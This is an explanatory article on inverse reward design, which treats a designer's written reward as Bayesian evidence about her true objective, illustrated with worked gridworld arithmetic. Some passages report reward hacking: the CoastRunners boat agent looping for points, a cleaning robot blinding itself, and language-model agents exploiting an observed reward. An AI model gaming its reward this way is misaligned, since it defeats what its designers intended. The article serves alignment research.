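# Inverse reward design as Bayesian inference over the true objective

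## The reward a designer writes and the reward she means

Inverse reward design (IRD) is a method for inferring what a person wants from an artificial agent, using the objective she wrote for it and the setting she had in mind when she wrote it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent chooses actions to maximize a numerical score called the reward. A designer writes the reward function, the rule that assigns this score. Designers usually treat the written function as the definition of the task, but IRD treats it as evidence about the task, since the designer may have left something out.

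### A robot with two routes

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a world where an agent acts step by step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a finite-horizon MDP, which has five parts. The set S contains the states the agent can be in, and the set A contains the actions it can take. A transition rule T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the chosen action. A reward function r assigns a number to each state. The horizon H is the finite number of steps the agent gets. The four parts other than r make up a world model, which describes how the world behaves but not what is good in it.

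A small wheeled robot moves around a gridworld, a board of square cells. Its state is the cell it stands on, and its actions are moves north, south, east or west. Each cell is dirt, grass or the target. A run ends after ten moves, called the horizon, or earlier if the robot reaches the target. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state at every time step. The optimal policy has the highest expected sum of rewards. Following a policy produces a trajectory, written ξ, which is the complete sequence of states and actions in one run.

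Suppose walls leave this robot two routes to the target. The short one crosses two cells of dirt and two of grass, and the long one crosses six cells of dirt. If the reward depends only on how many cells of each terrain the robot crosses, a trajectory ξ can be summarized by those totals, called its feature counts φ(ξ). In the order target, dirt, grass, the short route has counts (1, 2, 2) and the long route has (1, 6, 0).

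A linear reward multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

r(ξ; w) = w·φ(ξ)

With weights of +10 for the target, −1 for each cell of dirt and −3 for each cell of grass, the short route earns 10 − 2 − 6 = 2 and the long route earns 10 − 6 = 4, so the optimal policy takes the long route. If the grass weight were −1, the short route would earn 6 and be optimal. Both routes earn 4 when the grass weight is −2, so any weight below that produces the same behaviour on this map, whether −3 or −300.

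A linear reward over these features cannot express "grass is fine unless it is wet" without a feature for wet grass. Researchers still use linear rewards, though. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set out a process in which non-experts choose the terms of a linear reward and then fit its weights by answering questions about their preferences.

### Alice, Rob and the lava

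Hadfield-Menell and colleagues motivate their method with a story. Alice, an AI engineer, is building a navigation robot called Rob. She expects it to meet mostly grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those terrains. Using that system's output, she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob encounters a terrain Alice never considered, which the researchers make lava "for dramatic effect". Because the perception system has never processed anything like lava, its classification is meaningless, so the reward for crossing the lava is arbitrary and Rob may drive straight in.

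The true reward, with weights w*, expresses what Alice wants, including that Rob should stay out of lava. Rob never observes it. The proxy reward, with weights w̃, is the one she wrote down. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also distinguishes a true reward, unknown to the agent, from a proxy that the agent optimises, on the grounds that the true reward is too complex to codify exactly.

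The training environment, M̃, is the world model Alice had in mind when she wrote the proxy. The test environment is the world Rob ends up in, which may contain things that M̃ lacks.

The two-route example can illustrate all of this if we add one feature, a count of lava cells. Let Alice's true weights for target, dirt, grass and lava be (10, −1, −3, −10). Her proxy is (10, −1, −3, 0) because she didn't think of lava. Its implicit weight in the story is arbitrary, and zero is the simplest case. The test environment is the same as the training environment, except that the two grass cells are now lava.

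| Route | Target | Dirt | Grass | Lava | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, short | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Training, long | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Test, short | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | −12 |
| Test, long | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The proxy and the true reward give identical scores on the training map, so testing there could not have revealed the omission. On the test map, a literal agent, meaning one that maximises the proxy as written, takes the short route, which scores 8 points under the proxy but −12 under Alice's true reward.

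This is a negative side effect, a term from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A designer who writes an objective about only one task in effect expresses indifference to the rest of the environment. In the paper's example, a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, and it knocks over a vase in its path. Alice could add a penalty for lava, just as the vase's owner could add one for vases. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a large environment contains many other things a robot could disrupt, from electrical sockets to the walls of the room, and it may not be feasible to list and penalise every possible disruption.

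Reward hacking is a different failure, in which an easy solution maximises the written objective but defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess might switch off its own vision. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known real case, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

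The boat-racing example also shows why M̃ needs a careful definition. The lagoon was in the game from the start, so the agent failed in the environment it learned in. The designers had not accounted for the lagoon when they assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. M̃ stands for the designers' understanding of the game, which may differ from the simulator the agent trained in. When the two differ, a proxy can look sound to its designer and still fail in the training environment.

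Researchers often study the gap between the written reward and the intended one in small environments. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small grids with a reward that the agent receives and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers wanted. Language-model agents still show the gap. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on a text version of the boat race. The models settled into stepping back and forth on a single tile, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. Full laps would have earned a hidden score of about 50.

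### The reward design problem

Choosing a reward function is itself a decision problem, and it had a formal statement before IRD. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from a fitness function F, a measure of success that scores an agent's whole history h. They added a distribution over the environments the agent might face and a set of reward functions one could give it. The optimal reward function is the one whose owner achieves the highest expected fitness:

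optimal reward = argmax over r of E[F(h)], where h is the history of an agent that learns with reward r in a randomly drawn environment

Singh and colleagues found that fitness itself, the measure of what the designer wants, can be a poor choice of reward, even though it is the obvious one. In one of their gridworlds, food sits in one corner and water in another, and fitness goes up by one for each time step on which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst, and the size of the penalty mattered a good deal. Some rewards made being well watered so attractive that the agent ate too rarely.

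In 2010, Singh, Lewis and colleagues described an experiment in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* in which an agent moved through a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. Each time the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in another corridor. The agent could not see the worm until it stood on it, and it planned as though its current observation were the full state of the world. When rewarded only for eating, it ate about 1.1 worms on average in 10,000 steps, because it got stuck returning to places where it had found food before. An agent moving at random ate about 60. With the best reward the search found, the agent ate about 409. That reward gave most weight to actions the agent had not taken recently and much less to eating.

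All of this depends on the agent being limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. At eight steps or more, the agent could plan a path to the worm from anywhere on the grid, so no other reward could improve on the designer's own goal. At shorter planning depths, a different reward often made up for part of what the agent could not foresee. At zero steps, no reward helped because the agent moved at random.

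Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take over this problem and move the limitation from the agent to the designer. Their reward design problem has four parts:

P = ⟨r*, M̃, R̃, π(·|r̃, M̃)⟩

Here r* is the true reward function, M̃ the training environment and R̃ the set of proxy reward functions the designer could write. The last part, π(·|r̃, M̃), is an agent model: the probability of each trajectory when the agent has proxy r̃ and acts in M̃. The designer's task is to choose r̃ from R̃ so that the resulting behaviour earns a high reward under r*. (The star can mislead anyone who reads both literatures. Singh and colleagues put it on the best reward to hand over, whereas in IRD it marks the reward the designer really has in mind.)

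For Singh and colleagues, a gap between the designer's goal and the agent's reward can be deliberate and useful. In the 2017 paper, the gap comes from human mistakes. Judging by the definition, the formalism seems to allow both readings. Since the agent model is still part of the problem, a designer who deliberately writes an odd-looking proxy because it steers a weak planner well would also be solving the problem.

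*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the forward problem of finding a good reward to write. It builds on the 2009 formulation and replaces the fitness function with a score for how well a robot's behaviour matches a written instruction. A vision-language model writes candidate reward code, inspects the behaviour of robots trained on it, and revises the code. IRD instead starts from a proxy that somebody has already written and infers the true reward behind it.

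### Bayes' rule

An agent that does not take its written reward at face value needs a way to represent what else the designer might have meant. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested "reward uncertainty", in which the agent has a probability distribution over reward functions that reflects the assumption that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. This leaves open how to update the distribution based on the particular reward the designer wrote, which IRD does using Bayes' rule.

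Bayes' rule describes how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability, its plausibility before the evidence comes in. Its likelihood is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis were true. Multiply the two for every hypothesis, then divide each product by the sum of them all, so that the results add up to one. Those results are the posterior probabilities. In symbols, with ∝ for "is proportional to":

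P(hypothesis | evidence) ∝ P(evidence | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

Suppose half of all designers mind grass, and 90 percent of that half write a grass penalty into the proxy reward, compared with 30 percent of the other half. A proxy with a grass penalty then raises the probability that its designer minds grass from 50 percent to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), or 75 percent.

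## What inverse reward design asks, and the argument for it

To apply Bayes' rule to a proxy reward that a designer has written, an agent needs a model of how likely she would be to write it under each possible goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get this model by inverting the reward design problem. They assume that the designer has roughly solved the problem, and ask which true rewards would have made her proxy a good solution.

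### The inference problem

An inverse reward design problem has five parts:

⟨R, M̃, R̃, π(·|r̃, M̃), r̃⟩

R is the space of reward functions that might be the true reward, r*. The training environment M̃, the set of available proxies R̃ and the agent model π are the same as in the reward design problem, and r̃ is the proxy the designer wrote. The agent has all five parts but does not know which function in R is r*. In the Bayesian version, the agent also starts with a prior over R and tries to compute the posterior P(r* | r̃, M̃).

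The agent model describes how the designer expected the robot to behave in M̃ if she gave it a particular proxy, which may not be how the robot behaves now.

The sets R and R̃ can differ, and in Alice's case they have to. She never thought of lava, so every proxy she might have written has a lava weight of zero. R must also contain rewards with other lava weights, or the agent could never conclude that she minds lava. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), by Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, simulated designers choose among linear proxies, but the true reward is quadratic, meaning that it also puts weights on products of features. A weight on grass multiplied by wetness, for instance, could express "grass is fine unless it is wet". When the researchers restricted R to linear rewards, which excluded the true one, the agent became confident in a wrong reward and planned badly in new environments.

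### Assumption 1 and the role of context

Inferring the true reward from the proxy relies on the 2017 paper's Assumption 1, that designers tend to write proxies to the extent that "they lead to high true utility behavior in the training environment". "True utility" is the total reward under r*.

Under Assumption 1, how likely Alice is to write a proxy depends on what it makes the robot do, not on how close its weights are to the true ones. Suppose Rob plans perfectly. Grass weights of −3 and −300 both send him the long way round on Alice's training map, so she is equally likely to write either. A weight of −1 would send him over the grass, for a true reward of 2 instead of 4, so she is less likely to write it.

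The proxy she did write, (10, −1, −3, 0), gives the agent no evidence about whether her true lava weight is −10, 0 or +10. Her training map has no lava, so the long route earns 4 in all three cases, and the lava weight would not have changed how well any other proxy did. The agent's prior over lava weights therefore stays the same.

The same proxy would be strong evidence about lava if Alice's training environment had been the map in which two lava cells replace the grass. On that map, her proxy sends Rob along the short route, which earns 8 + 2L under a true lava weight of L, while the long route earns 4. The proxy is therefore a good choice only if L is above −2. A designer whose true weight was −10 would probably have noticed the problem and added a penalty. An agent that knows Alice used this map should conclude that she doesn't much mind lava.

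Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to pragmatics, the study of how listeners use context to infer more than a sentence's literal meaning. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. An IRD agent reasons the same way about the proxies a designer could have written but didn't. Those alternatives are informative only if they would have changed the robot's behaviour, so the agent needs to know M̃.

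### The argument in four steps

The case for IRD can be set out like this:

1. A designer judges a proxy by the behaviour it produces.
2. She judges that behaviour only in the environments she considered.
3. So the proxy's scores for anything absent from those environments are weak evidence of what she wants.
4. So the agent should keep other rewards open for those things.

If the first two claims are true, the other two follow fairly directly, because something that never affected what Alice saw can't have affected her choice. But the first two are empirical claims about designers, and some designers don't work that way. The third doesn't help an agent that doesn't know which environments she considered. The fourth limits the agent's doubt to absent things, which may be too narrow.

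### A designer who works from principle

Most designers do seem to look at behaviour. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92 percent said they used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. Booth and colleagues say their findings support IRD's view that a written reward is only an observation about the goal.

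Their other results fit it less well. They asked 30 experts to design a reward for a simple gridworld, and found that the experts typically judged how good each state and action was on its own. Reinforcement learning agents maximise the total reward over a whole run, which can favour quite different behaviour. 53 percent of the experts wrote a reward whose optimal policy differed significantly from what they intended.

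Suppose Alice works this way. Her true grass weight is −3, so she wants Rob to take the long route, but she never watches him drive. She compares the terrains one cell at a time, decides that grass is somewhat worse than dirt, and writes −1.5. Under her proxy, the short route now earns 10 − 2 − 3 = 5 and the long one earns 4, so Rob drives over the grass. An agent that relies on Assumption 1 assumes that Alice was content with this route. Holding her other weights fixed, it concludes that her true grass weight is probably above −2 and can't rule out that she likes grass, so it would have done better to take the −1.5 literally.

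The inference also discards information when a principled designer gets her numbers right. If Alice wrote −3 because she would accept three cells of dirt to avoid one of grass, the exact figure reflects her preference, but on this map the agent learns only that the weight is probably below −2.

One repair is an observation model in which, with some probability, the designer chooses a proxy for the behaviour it produces, and otherwise writes down numbers close to her true weights, whatever behaviour they lead to. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives some reason to include the second possibility. In its experiment, 99 participants advised tourists on which mushrooms to pick, either by telling them to pick a particular mushroom or by describing what one feature, such as spots, was worth. Exaggerating a feature's value would sometimes have steered the tourist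 better, but participants regularly gave the true value instead. An agent that knows people do this can take their numbers more literally than Assumption 1 alone would allow.

This wouldn't fix the habit of judging states one at a time, which is a bias, not random noise around good behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed their simple error model as a limitation of the 2017 paper and planned to study designers who make systematic errors.

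### A hazard the simulator lacked

Suppose instead that Alice did think of lava. She gave it a weight of −10, but her simulator had no lava, so she never saw the weight's effect. If the agent takes M̃ to be the simulator, every lava weight produces the same behaviour there, so the agent ignores Alice's direct warning and learns no more from −10 than from 0.

An agent that plans for the worst case would avoid lava anyway, so this mistake might do little harm. The harm would be clearer if Alice had written +5 for a charging pad that her simulator lacked, because the same agent would stay off the pad.

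The agent wrongly assumes that M̃ is the simulator, when the world Alice had in mind contained lava. Modeling this may require several environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) uses a set of them and makes a proxy likely to the extent that it leads to high true reward summed over the whole set. If the set includes a map with lava, Alice's −10 is again evidence that she doesn't like lava, because it makes Rob take the long way on that map, which would be a poor choice for a designer who liked lava.

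Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, offer a way to model someone who thinks beyond the case in front of her. A speaker gives advice to a listener who will face H situations, of which the speaker can see only the first. The speaker values a piece of advice u by

U(u) = U_present(u) + (H − 1) × U_future(u)

where U_present is the reward the listener earns in the visible situation and U_future is the average over situations that might come later. With H = 1 this is the ordinary reward design problem with one known environment. With a larger H, it can make sense to warn someone about a poisonous mushroom that doesn't grow in this patch. Alice's lava penalty has the same structure, with her simulator as the present and the worlds she imagines as the future.

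### When the agent does not know what she considered

In practice, the agent may have to guess what Alice had in mind. If it assumes she considered less than she did, it discards her warnings. It can also assume she considered more than she did and read her silence as approval. For example, an agent that wrongly believes she tested on a lava map will take her zero reward for lava as a sign that lava is fine.

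The second mistake looks more dangerous. In simulations, Sumers and colleagues paired a speaker who cared only about the visible patch with a listener who assumed a longer horizon H. The listener generalised too far and did worse than one who took the words literally. For IRD, this means a bad guess about context can be worse than no inference at all.

Their remedy is to infer the context along with the reward. Applied to IRD, the agent would put a prior on M̃ as well, and add up over the possibilities:

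P(w* | w̃) ∝ P(w*) × Σ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) P(M̃), where the sum runs over candidate training environments

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Alice had lava in mind. It expects her proxy to include a lava penalty with probability 90 percent if she did and 5 percent if she didn't, since she might have copied an old template. A weight of −10 on lava then raises the chance that she was thinking of it to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), about 82 percent, so the agent should take the warning seriously. A weight of 0 lowers the chance to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), under 3 percent, so the agent learns almost nothing about lava from the zero, which also seems right.

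The mushroom experiment tested the same idea on people. Sumers and colleagues told participants how many more patches each tourist would visit, then measured how well different listeners would do in future patches after hearing the advice.

| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the words literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes a fixed horizon (two versions) | 0.83 and 0.91 |
| Knows the horizon | 0.93 |
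| Infers the horizon | 0.94 |

Even knowing the horizon worked slightly worse than inferring it, because participants didn't follow the theory exactly. The fixed guesses also beat reading the advice literally, so with real advice a wrong guess did less harm on average than the simulations might suggest. But a prior over all the worlds a designer might have pictured is much more complex than a horizon, which is a single number. Such a prior only helps if it includes a world close to the right one.

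He and Dragan avoid the guesswork by letting the robot choose the environments. The robot looks for the environment that would be most informative about the true reward and shows it to the designer, who revises her proxy to suit. The robot then knows which environments she considered, since it proposed them. This works best when the pool of candidate environments covers everything the robot will meet after deployment, because the robot can't propose an environment with lava, for example, if the pool doesn't contain one.

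### Terms that only speed up learning

A proxy can also differ from what its designer wants on things that were present in the training environment. Designers often reward intermediate steps so that an agent learns faster, which is called reward shaping. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell showing that some shaping terms can be added without changing the optimal policy. IRD can handle these terms without modification, because its inference depends only on the behaviour a proxy leads to, and these terms don't change that behaviour.

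Ad hoc shaping usually changes the optimal policy, and the damage can be severe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give a three-state example in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone with reward −1, and then a goal with a large reward M, after which it returns to the common state. If M = 20 and the agent has a 1 percent chance per step of leaving the common state, a full round takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step.

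Suppose the designer now puts a reward of M/20 = 1 on the stepping stone to encourage the agent along. Under this proxy, going round earns 21 per round, or about 0.21 per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. A perfect planner therefore stays there forever and gets a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible in this world.

An IRD agent could misinterpret that proxy. If its agent model is a perfect planner, it calculates that the proxy leads to staying on the stepping stone, and infers that the designer wanted this. But she may have watched a half-trained learner that went to the stepping stone for the bonus and then reached the goal by chance.

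So the fix is to make the agent model describe the learner the designer used. Lee and colleagues' definition of reward design already includes a learning algorithm, which takes an environment and a reward and returns a policy. With the right learner in the model, the proxy looks like a good choice because it got the agent to the goal, and the agent can infer that the goal is what matters. Booth and colleagues' study suggests that such details matter, since 68 percent of their experts had overfitted their reward to one algorithm or its settings. However, the agent must know how the designer trained her robot, and simulating a training run for each possible proxy would take far more computation than solving a small planning problem.

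Shaping also shows that the argument's last step is worded too narrowly. The agent should treat other rewards as possible wherever they would have led to equally good behaviour in training, including other rewards for things Alice saw every day.

### A proxy with no training environment

The same three researchers model the written reward differently in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, their 2026 paper. There, an environment ρ* gives the probability of each outcome under each policy, and the proxy r̂ satisfies

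r̂ ⊥ ρ* | r*

Given the true reward, the proxy is independent of the environment in which the agent acts. The agent knows ρ* completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂.

This model has no counterpart to M̃, but IRD doesn't necessarily contradict it. If M̃ is fixed in advance, an IRD proxy depends only on the true reward and the designer's random errors, and the condition holds. The condition fails when the training environment carries information about the world the agent will face, as a designer would normally hope it does. The larger difference is that this model's agent maximises the proxy as written, without reasoning about where it came from.

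The paper's main theorem gives the least information a proxy must carry for such an agent to be safe:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL( Bern(V†) ‖ Bern(V̄ + σ̄/2) )

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, in bits. V† is the lowest expected true reward that counts as safe. V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward from optimising an objective chosen without information about the designer or the environment. Bern(x) is a coin that lands heads with probability x, and KL measures how much two such coins differ. p is an upper bound on the probability, averaged over environments, that a capable agent can bring about any single outcome.

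With V† = 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the KL term is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The number is large because any one safe outcome the designer identifies will probably be unreachable, so she has to list many. For an agent that maintains software, the researchers suggest that a single outcome might take terabytes to specify and the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes.

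Holding a posterior isn't enough by itself to free an agent from this bound. The paper's appendix considers an agent that replaces the proxy with the posterior mean E[r* | r̂], the average true reward given what the designer wrote. That agent does at least as well as the literal one, but the same bound applies because averaging can't add information about r*. This result covers an IRD agent that maximises expected reward. Knowing the training environment helps it read the proxy correctly, but the length of what Alice wrote still limits how much she can have told it.

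The theorem also seems to apply to worst-case planning, at least when each policy leads to one outcome with certainty. The lowest reward among the posterior samples is a fixed score for each outcome, and the theorem covers agents that maximise fixed scores.

But the theorem also requires the true rewards of different outcomes to be independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the rest. (An extension lets outcomes within a cluster share a reward, with independence between clusters.) Rewards in Rob's world are not independent, because the same four weights determine the reward of every trajectory. The theorem therefore doesn't directly apply to small gridworlds with linear rewards. It is a concern for worlds too complicated to describe with a short list of features, where R is also most likely to leave out the true reward.

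The theory also covers only rewards that the designer specifies once, before the agent learns about its environment. It doesn't cover agents that use their posterior to decide when to ask the designer a question, though the researchers name such queries as one way to reduce the risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expected follow-up questions to the designer to be key to dealing with misspecified objectives.

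## How likely each proxy is, given a true reward

Assumption 1 does not specify how strongly designers tend towards proxies that lead to good behaviour in training. The observation model does, by giving a formula for the probability that a designer with true reward w*, who has the training environment M̃ in mind, writes the proxy w̃. The same formula is the likelihood when the agent holds the proxy fixed and compares true rewards.

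We can calculate every step in a small version of Alice's problem. The training map has the same two routes as before, a long one over six cells of dirt and a short one over two cells of dirt and two of grass. The agent knows that Alice values the target at +10 and dirt at −1. It doesn't know whether her true weight for grass is −1 or −4, or whether her true weight for lava, which isn't on the training map, is −5 or +5. All four combinations start out equally likely. Alice can write only two proxies, both with lava at 0, and she chooses the one with grass at −4 over the one with grass at −1.

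### What Alice expects Rob to do

For the agent model, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice expects Rob to follow the maximum entropy trajectory distribution, which comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

π(ξ | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(w̃·φ(ξ))

(The 2017 paper has w in this exponent, but it must mean w̃, since the proxy is the only reward Rob has.)

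Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Ziebart and colleagues wanted a model of behaviour whose average feature counts match those in a set of demonstrations. Many distributions over trajectories meet this condition, so they picked the one with the highest entropy, because it favours no trajectory more than the feature counts require. Under this distribution, trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra point of reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by e, about 2.72.

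Under the −4 proxy, the long route earns 4 and the short one earns 10 − 2 − 8 = 0. If these are Rob's only two trajectories, he takes the long one with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + e⁰) = 0.982. Under the −1 proxy, the short route earns 6 and the long one still earns 4, so he takes the short one with probability e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁴) = 0.881.

Averaging the feature counts, weighted by these probabilities, gives the expected feature counts, φ̃. The expected counts for target, dirt and grass are (1, 5.93, 0.04) under the −4 proxy and (1, 2.48, 1.76) under the −1 proxy.

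The number of routes on the map also affects the probabilities, because the distribution treats every trajectory as a separate option. If Rob could cross the grass in three equally short ways, he would take the long route under the −4 proxy with probability e⁴/(e⁴ + 3), or 0.948. Some other models assign probabilities to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two approaches on a small road network with three equally good paths. Their own model gives each path a probability of one third. The action-by-action model gives one path 50 percent and the other two 25 percent each, because of where the paths branch.

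A noisy Rob also gives Alice a reason to exaggerate. Unlike a perfect planner, he takes the long route more often when the grass weight is more negative. He takes it 88 percent of the time at −3 and almost always at −300, so a designer who dislikes grass does slightly better with −300. The speakers that Sumers and colleagues simulated behaved similarly, often exaggerating a feature's value when they cared mainly about the mushroom patch in view.

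### From behaviour to a probability

Since the true reward is linear, its expected value under a proxy is simply w*·φ̃. If Alice's true grass weight is −4, the −4 proxy scores 3.93 and the −1 proxy scores 0.48. A perfect designer would always write the higher-scoring proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a designer who usually does well:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) = exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*)

Z(w*) = Σ exp(β w*·φ̃ᵥ), where the sum runs over every proxy v she could have written

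Here φ̃ᵥ denotes the expected feature counts under proxy v. The normalising constant Z makes the probabilities of the available proxies add up to one, and with infinitely many proxies the sum becomes an integral. The designer's rationality, β, sets how reliably she picks good proxies.

The rule is much older than IRD. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) trace it to the choice axiom of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, under which people choose each option with probability proportional to its desirability. Making desirability an exponential function of reward gives the formula above.

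### The two routes, worked through

The arithmetic is easier if Rob plans perfectly, because φ̃ is then just the feature counts of the best trajectory under the proxy. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses this version of the model. In it, Rob always takes the short route under the −1 proxy and the long route under the −4 proxy.

Alice's true reward for the long route is 10 − 6 = 4, regardless of her true grass weight. For the short route, it is 10 − 2 − 2 = 6 if that weight is −1, and 10 − 2 − 8 = 0 if it is −4. With β = 0.5, the agent halves each reward and takes the exponential of the result.

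| True grass weight | Score for writing −1 | Score for writing −4 | Z | Probability of writing −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | e³ = 20.09 | e² = 7.39 | 27.47 | 7.39 / 27.47 = 0.269 |
| −4 | e⁰ = 1 | e² = 7.39 | 8.39 | 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.881 |

Neither route crosses lava, so the likelihood is the same for both lava weights. Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by the prior of 0.25 and divides by the total, which is 0.575.

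| True grass | True lava | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | 0.25 × 0.269 = 0.067 | 0.117 |
| −1 | +5 | 0.25 × 0.269 = 0.067 | 0.117 |
| −4 | −5 | 0.25 × 0.881 = 0.220 | 0.383 |
| −4 | +5 | 0.25 × 0.881 = 0.220 | 0.383 |

Adding the last two rows gives a probability of 0.766 that Alice's true grass weight is −4, up from 0.5. The probability that her true lava weight is −5 is unchanged, since the two rows with that weight add up to 0.117 + 0.383 = 0.5.

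If Alice instead expects the noisy, maximum entropy Rob, the likelihoods are 0.849 and 0.297, and the posterior for −4 falls to 0.741. Rob sometimes takes the other route whichever proxy she writes, so her choice matters less to her and is weaker evidence of what she wants.

Ratner and colleagues ask designers for a separate proxy for each of several training environments. They assume the proxies are independent given the true reward, so the likelihoods multiply. If Alice had written −4 separately for two maps like this one, the likelihoods would be 0.881² = 0.776 and 0.269² = 0.072, and the posterior for −4 would rise to 0.915.

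### Why Z cannot be dropped

Z depends on Alice's true reward, so it doesn't cancel from the Bayesian calculation as a factor shared by every hypothesis would. In the example, Z is 27.47 if her true grass weight is −1 and 8.39 if it is −4. It can be mistaken for a shared factor because it doesn't depend on which proxy she wrote.

Without Z, the agent would learn nothing here. The proxy the designer wrote leads to the long route, which has no grass and earns 4 under either true weight, so the numerator is 7.39 in both cases. All the evidence comes from the proxy she rejected, −1, which would have earned 6 if she hardly minded grass but 0 if she hated it.

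Leaving out Z can also make the agent confident without evidence. Suppose the agent thinks the target might be worth 100 to Alice instead of 10. Both proxies get Rob to the target, so her choice between them isn't evidence of how much she values it. But the extra 90 points would multiply the numerator by e⁴⁵, and an agent that ignored Z would become almost certain that the target was worth 100. With Z included, the factor cancels because it multiplies both the numerator and Z. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as calibration, and prove that shifting the features of every trajectory by the same amount leaves the posterior unchanged.

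The total of 0.575 in the worked example normalises the posterior over true rewards and is a different constant from Z. Mindermann and colleagues point out that computing this total needs no extra planning. Computing Z does, because the agent has to work out what Rob would do under every proxy Alice could have written. That is easy with two proxies but not with thousands, so the 2017 paper approximates Z.

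### How reliable a designer Alice is

The effect of β is easiest to see by changing it and leaving everything else alone.

| β | Probability of writing −4 if true weight is −4 | Probability of writing −4 if true weight is −1 | Posterior for −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.450 | 0.571 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.766 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.119 | 0.892 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.018 | 0.982 |
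| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

At β = 0, Alice picks a proxy at random, so the agent learns nothing from it. At moderate values she makes mistakes, but those that lose her more points are rarer. With β = 0.5, she writes the wrong proxy 27 percent of the time when that loses her 2 points and 12 percent of the time when it loses her 4.

As β goes to infinity, Alice writes only proxies that are at least as good as every alternative, and the likelihood becomes a constraint on the true reward. On this map, her choice implies that the true grass weight is at most −2, the weight at which the two routes earn the same reward. But if her true weight is −1 and she writes −4 by mistake, the agent gives the true weight a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise that probability.

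Mindermann and colleagues give similar advice about β. Setting it too low wastes information, setting it too high can lead to overfitting, and people applying the method may need to tune it to their own data. They used β = 0.5 both to simulate designers and to interpret their choices. Their experiments therefore show how well the inference works when the agent has the right β, which isn't guaranteed with a human designer.

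A β of 0.5 also means little unless we know the scale of the rewards. The formula contains only the product of β and w*, so multiplying all the true weights by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten. Suppose the agent also considered a true reward of (100, −10, −40) for target, dirt and grass. This expresses the same preferences as (10, −1, −4), but a designer who held it would write the −4 proxy almost every time instead of 88 percent of the time. The agent would slightly favour the larger weights for no good reason. Fixing the range of possible weights in advance helps, and Mindermann and colleagues do this by keeping them between −9 and 9.

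### Where the exponential comes from

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human feedback as choices of this sort. It justifies making the probability grow exponentially with reward by deriving the rule for a person who settles for nearly optimal results. Herbert Simon called this satisficing. He argued that people with limited time and attention look for an option that is good enough rather than the best one.

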